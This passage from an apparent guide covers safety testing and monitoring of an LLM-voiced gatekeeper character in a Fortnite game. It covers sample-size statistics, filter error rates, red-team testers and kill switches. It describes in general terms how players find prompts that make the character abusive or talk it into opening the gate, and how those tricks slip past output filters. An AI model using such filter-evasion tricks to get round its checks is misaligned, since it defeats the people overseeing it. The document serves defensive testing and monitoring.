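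Fairness is another requirement that a security catalogue doesn't cover well. The gatekeeper's model processes sound, so it could respond differently to the same plea in a child's voice or a foreign accent. Microsoft's team looked for gender bias in an image generator by sending it each prompt 50 times and labelling the people in the pictures. A creator could similarly test the gatekeeper by playing recordings of the same plea in different voices and counting how often it admits each one. Fifty runs per voice would detect only a large difference, such as 60% against 40%, but a much smaller one would matter in a ranked tournament.

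### How many clean conversations are enough?

Suppose players hold 100,000 conversations a day with the gatekeeper. As on the Fortnite islands, 300 representative conversations without a failure still allow a rate near 1%, which here means up to 1,000 failures a day. By the same reasoning, showing with 95% confidence that there is no more than one a day takes n clean conversations, where

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99999 ≈ 300,000.

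At three minutes each, these conversations would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. Software therefore has to play most of the visitors and judge the replies. If the judging software misses a fifth of the failures, the studio needs about 375,000 conversations with nothing flagged. If the tests find one genuine failure, the studio needs about 474,000 conversations containing only that failure to support the same claim.

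A small studio can't run the large test for every fault, and it shouldn't try. The level check needs only a few tests, and an occasional wrong verdict on a weak plea does little harm as long as the level check works. The large test is worth running for abusive speech or a cruel answer to a distressed child.

Even 300,000 clean conversations give too optimistic a forecast, because the calculation assumes that live players will behave like the test visitors. Suppose an unusual approach makes the gatekeeper abusive, but only one ordinary conversation in a million uses it. The tests would miss it about 74% of the time, while players in the live game would find it after about ten days on average. If one of them posts a clip, and 2,000 others try the approach the next day with a 50% success rate, there will be 1,000 failures that day that the tests didn't predict, even though they measured ordinary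 play correctly.

Running more ordinary tests won't solve this. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will make it do so. The studio also needs skilled testers who try to break the character, and it should report their results separately, for example as the number of messages they need for each success, as in *Gandalf*. The testers should share successful attacks with one another, because players will do the same.

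### A good filter still blocks good lines

When bad lines are rare, even an accurate filter can block mostly harmless ones. Suppose the gatekeeper speaks a million lines and 1,000 of them are bad. A filter that catches 99% of the bad lines blocks 990 and lets ten through. If it also wrongly blocks 0.5% of the 999,000 good lines, that adds 4,995, so about five in six blocked lines are harmless.

The filter blocks about five good lines for each bad one it catches. That may be reasonable when the bad lines are sexual remarks to children, since few parents would mind, but it is too strict for mild rudeness from a gruff gatekeeper, so different subjects need different thresholds.

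The false positives also affect a large share of players, since someone who hears 50 good lines has a 22% chance of losing at least one. In the forum post *[persona] Can't prevent AI from NOT addressing the player*, the stock replacement was "I am not here to talk about these things". At the gate, an honest player would probably take that as a rejection and walk away. A line that asks them to put their case another way would do less damage.

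The studio could add a second filter with the same error rates. If the two filters made their mistakes independently, the results would be as follows:

| Rule | Bad lines that pass | Good lines blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 10 | 4,995 |
| Block if either filter objects | 0.1 | 9,965 |
| Block only if both object | 20 | 25 |

The last rule looks attractive and adds little computation, because the second filter needs to read only the 5,985 lines that the first one flagged. But two filters trained on similar examples will often make the same mistakes, so the rule would block more good lines than the table suggests, and an "either" rule would let through more bad ones. The studio should measure how often its two filters are wrong about the same lines.

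The 99% could also easily drop, because it describes a particular collection of bad lines, and players who want a clip will look for lines that get through. If a trick that defeats the filter spreads and produces 500 bad lines, all 500 reach the voice, regardless of the filter's earlier average.

### Watching the gate after release

According to Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, players' reports and the attached text logs go to Epic. The creator therefore needs other signs of problems, and the gate can provide some without storing what anyone said.

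The most useful measure is a count of refused admissions. The model has the player's level in its input, so it should never return "worthy" for someone below level 20. Each time it does, the code keeps the gate shut and adds one to a counter. A few errors are normal, but two hundred in an evening, from many different players, probably mean that a trick is spreading. The trick hasn't opened the gate, but the same players may be getting the gatekeeper to say things that the counter can't detect.

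The creator can also record how many exchanges each successful plea takes. If the typical number falls from eight to one overnight, players have found either a very good argument or a shortcut, and someone has to test it at the gate to find out which.

The creator should repeat all the tests after a platform update or a change of model, and run a fixed sample every day. A small rise in failures may be due to chance. Even if the underlying failure rate hadn't changed, a rise from two failures in 1,000 conversations to five, or a more uneven one, would occur about 23% of the time. A rise from two to nine would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so it is a good reason to investigate. Some of the test conversations should be new each time, because repeatedly correcting the same faults may produce a character that is safe only on the old questions.

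When something goes wrong, the creator should be able to switch off part of the character. In Epic's sample code, setting up a structured output returns an object that the code can later use to cancel that output. Cancelling it would disconnect the model's verdict from the gate but leave the gatekeeper able to chat, which is enough if he is only admitting the wrong people. If he is abusive, the code should detach every player from him at once. The person on duty should be able to do either without waiting for a new release of the game or finding the programmer who wrote the gate.

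The code could also throw the switch automatically after a set number of refused admissions. This is faster than waiting for a person, but it lets one player close the gatekeeper to everyone. Counting distinct players instead of attempts makes that harder.

A scripted gatekeeper should then take over. Epic Games already supplies a tool for writing dialogue trees, and the replacement needs only a greeting, a couple of questions and a check that lets in everyone at level 20 or above. Players can't persuade a character who has only scripted lines, and it would be unfair to keep them out of the tournament because the model was off.

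The creator will probably need this replacement even if nobody attacks the character. When Epic Games opened publishing, it warned that it might introduce rate limits as it learned how much capacity the characters used. If the gatekeeper reached such a limit ten minutes before the tournament, players would be affected just as if it had been switched off. The creator should test the replacement by disconnecting the model in the middle of a plea and checking that the written character appears, has access to the player's level and opens the gate.
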